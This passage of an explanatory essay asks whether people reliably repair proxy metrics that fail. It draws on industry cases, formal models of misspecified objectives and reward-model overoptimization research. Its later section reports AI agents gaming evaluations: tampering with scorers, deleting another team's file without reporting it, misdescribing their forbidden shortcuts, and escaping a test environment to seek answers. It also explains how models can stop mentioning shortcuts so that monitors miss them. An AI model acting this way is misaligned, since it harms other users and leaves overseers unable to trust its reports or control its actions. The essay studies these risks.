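| Google search | Google, users and journalists | Repeated rounds since at least 2005 | New signals, penalties and spam updates | Yes for rankings, not for honest sites' lost income |
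| Zillow | Zillow, through its losses | Months after it raised its offers | Zillow closed the business | No, it had already overpaid |

Five of the nine cases broadly fit the optimistic account, in which a product stays in use while its operator repairs it: YouTube, Facebook's feed, ChatGPT, e-rater and Google search. Zillow and the Australian government ended their programs instead, and several police departments stopped using the software. Optum showed that it could fix most of Impact Pro's measured bias, but it is unclear whether patients benefited.

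The table can't show how often people discover bad proxies, because it includes only discovered ones. Suppose 100 hospitals use biased scores and researchers get access to data from ten of them. The public record might then contain ten discoveries and no misses, although 90 biased scores remain in use. Researchers discovered Impact Pro's bias only because one hospital shared its data.

### What repair depends on

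To notice that a proxy has failed, people need a measure of the goal that doesn't come from the proxy. Researchers found the bias in Impact Pro by comparing its scores with patients' health, and Zillow learned from resale prices that it had overpaid for homes. An independent measure can still be too narrow. Google's paid raters missed the problem of content farms because they were judging relevance rather than quality.

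Whoever controls the system also needs a reason to act. Australian officials had a legal warning before Robodebt began, but they had promised large savings. Facebook put protecting its engagement score ahead of extending a fix for false content. Zillow acted quickly once it was losing its own money.

Even a fast repair helps less if it can't reverse the harm. A company can restore an old ranking formula in a day, but correcting a healthcare algorithm doesn't undo a year of missed care. Repair also helps less when feedback is slow. Zillow bought thousands of homes before it could learn what most of them would sell for.

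Nine cases chosen because they are well known can't prove that these conditions are necessary or sufficient. But a mathematical model of repair relies on very similar conditions.

### Goals with missing parts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a machine that optimizes a proxy, which is an incomplete description of what a person wants. The person values L attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only J of them. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually requires reducing another. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

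Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality. The table uses invented starting values and assumes no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
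|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Someone who stopped checking at the middle row would find that raising the proxy had helped overall. After that row, the proxy keeps rising, but the total falls below its starting value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, whatever optimization method the machine uses. The proof assumes that moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough, and that the machine eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go. Real companies often stop earlier, and new technology can sometimes improve several attributes at once.

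If a person keeps updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most, each small step can be a guaranteed improvement. This requires that the machine not waste resources, that it change the world slowly relative to how often the proxy is updated, and that it not interfere with the updates. If the machine might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

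The guarantee also assumes that the person can see the whole state of the world, including attributes missing from the proxy. Yet the paper describes community well-being as extremely hard to measure. The model therefore supports the optimists' view only where people can recognize a loss they couldn't write into the objective.

### How repeated feedback delays the decline

Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in their experiments on language models, where a large "gold" reward model played the part of human judges. The curve for a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning differs slightly from the curve for picking the best of many answers, which was R = d(α − βd):

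R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold model's score, and d is the distance from the chatbot's original behavior. α reflects the early gains from optimization, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors overtake them. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain has disappeared at about 2.7 times that distance.

These curves can predict results beyond the data used to choose their formula. For the method of picking the best answer, the researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

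They also worked out what should happen if developers repeatedly collect fresh judgments and train a new reward model. With k equal rounds, the formula becomes:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The table shows the result for invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Distance d | Score with one round | Score with four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 7.4 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 10.9 | −2.1 | 5.4 |
| 29.6 | −20.5 | 0 |

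Four rounds let the chatbot move four times as far before its score starts to fall, and its peak score is four times as high. This is good theoretical support for repeated repair, but it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it and expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

The result also depends on the gold model, which is correct by definition in these experiments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people really want. If human raters prefer flattery, each new reward model trained on new ratings will score flattery higher too.

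More recent work suggests that fixing one visible flaw may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits training methods with no separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Chatbots trained this way can learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

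*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the location of the peak must also depend on how many human comparisons were used to train the proxy. A limit that was safe for one reward model may therefore be too loose for another.

### When pushing harder is harmless

Some proxies never reach a point where further optimization hurts the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and examines how G changes as people accept only options with increasingly high values of M. The effect is "benign" if the proxy stops being informative among the remaining options but the goal still rises toward its maximum. It is "weak" if the goal stays below some limit short of its maximum, and "strong" if the goal falls to its minimum.

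The effect is benign when the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. Earlier work had assumed that the error was independent of the goal, but Majka and El-Mhamdi allow them to be related. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the average goal among options with M above a high threshold m is approximately:

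m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, the goal rises by about two thirds of a point for each point added to the threshold. The condition on the variances matters because with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the same fraction is −0.25, so stricter selection lowers the goal even though every distribution is a bell curve.

Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, can be far worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to occur when the goal value is low. Most of the options with the highest proxy values then have huge errors, and the average goal value among these options falls toward zero.

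In this example, the damage grows as extreme errors become rarer, because it then takes an even lower value of the goal to produce one. This is only one carefully chosen case, but it shows that the relationship between goal and error can matter as much as the size of the errors. None of these results includes people or systems that deliberately exploit the proxy.

Majka and El-Mhamdi note that in practice nobody can observe the goal or the error directly. A developer whose product has improved so far may have a benign proxy, or may not have reached the peak yet.

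### Cheating by current AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, now provide more direct evidence. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

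*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and reported nothing.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. Such a wide range suggests that frequent cheating is not inevitable, which supports the optimists. But the rates don't explain why the models differ, and they include only cheating that Gray Swan's tests can detect. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which should help the test stay independent.

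Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is and mislead users when success is hard to verify. It adds that more capable models could find unexpected ways to cheat or put more effort into hiding their cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts. When asked afterwards, the models called this wrong less than half the time, so developers can't rely on a model's own account to find cheating.

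Cheating can also cause harm outside a test. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

A repair can also damage the measure people use to check whether it worked. Developers can often spot a shortcut by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If they penalize the model whenever that reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

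Suppose a model takes 30 shortcuts in 100 tasks and mentions 20 of them. After the penalty, it still takes 30 but mentions only 5. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a 75% drop and think the repair worked, although the hidden shortcuts rose from 10 to 25. Checking what the model did in each task would reveal the problem.

### What past repairs can support

Past repairs suggest that people will probably improve a bad proxy and keep the product useful if they can check progress toward the goal without relying on the proxy, have a reason to act, can reverse the harm and have time to respond. Much consumer software meets these conditions reasonably well, so there is no reason to expect every flawed metric to end in disaster.

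Industry's repair of bad proxies does not show that people will repair the proxies of much more capable AI systems in time. The faults people have found may not be a fair sample of all faults. Both the experiments and the theory also show that a proxy which worked under moderate pressure may fail under much stronger pressure.

It would be just as unsound to conclude that the risk is unmanageable. The theorems imply severe losses only under particular assumptions, and repeatedly correcting a proxy can help a great deal when the people judging the results can recognize good ones.

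Developers could test the claim that the risk is manageable more directly by planting known faults in a system and counting how many their reviewers find. If reviewers found 12 out of 20, the developers would know that their checks miss many faults of that kind, which they couldn't learn from a list of successful repairs.
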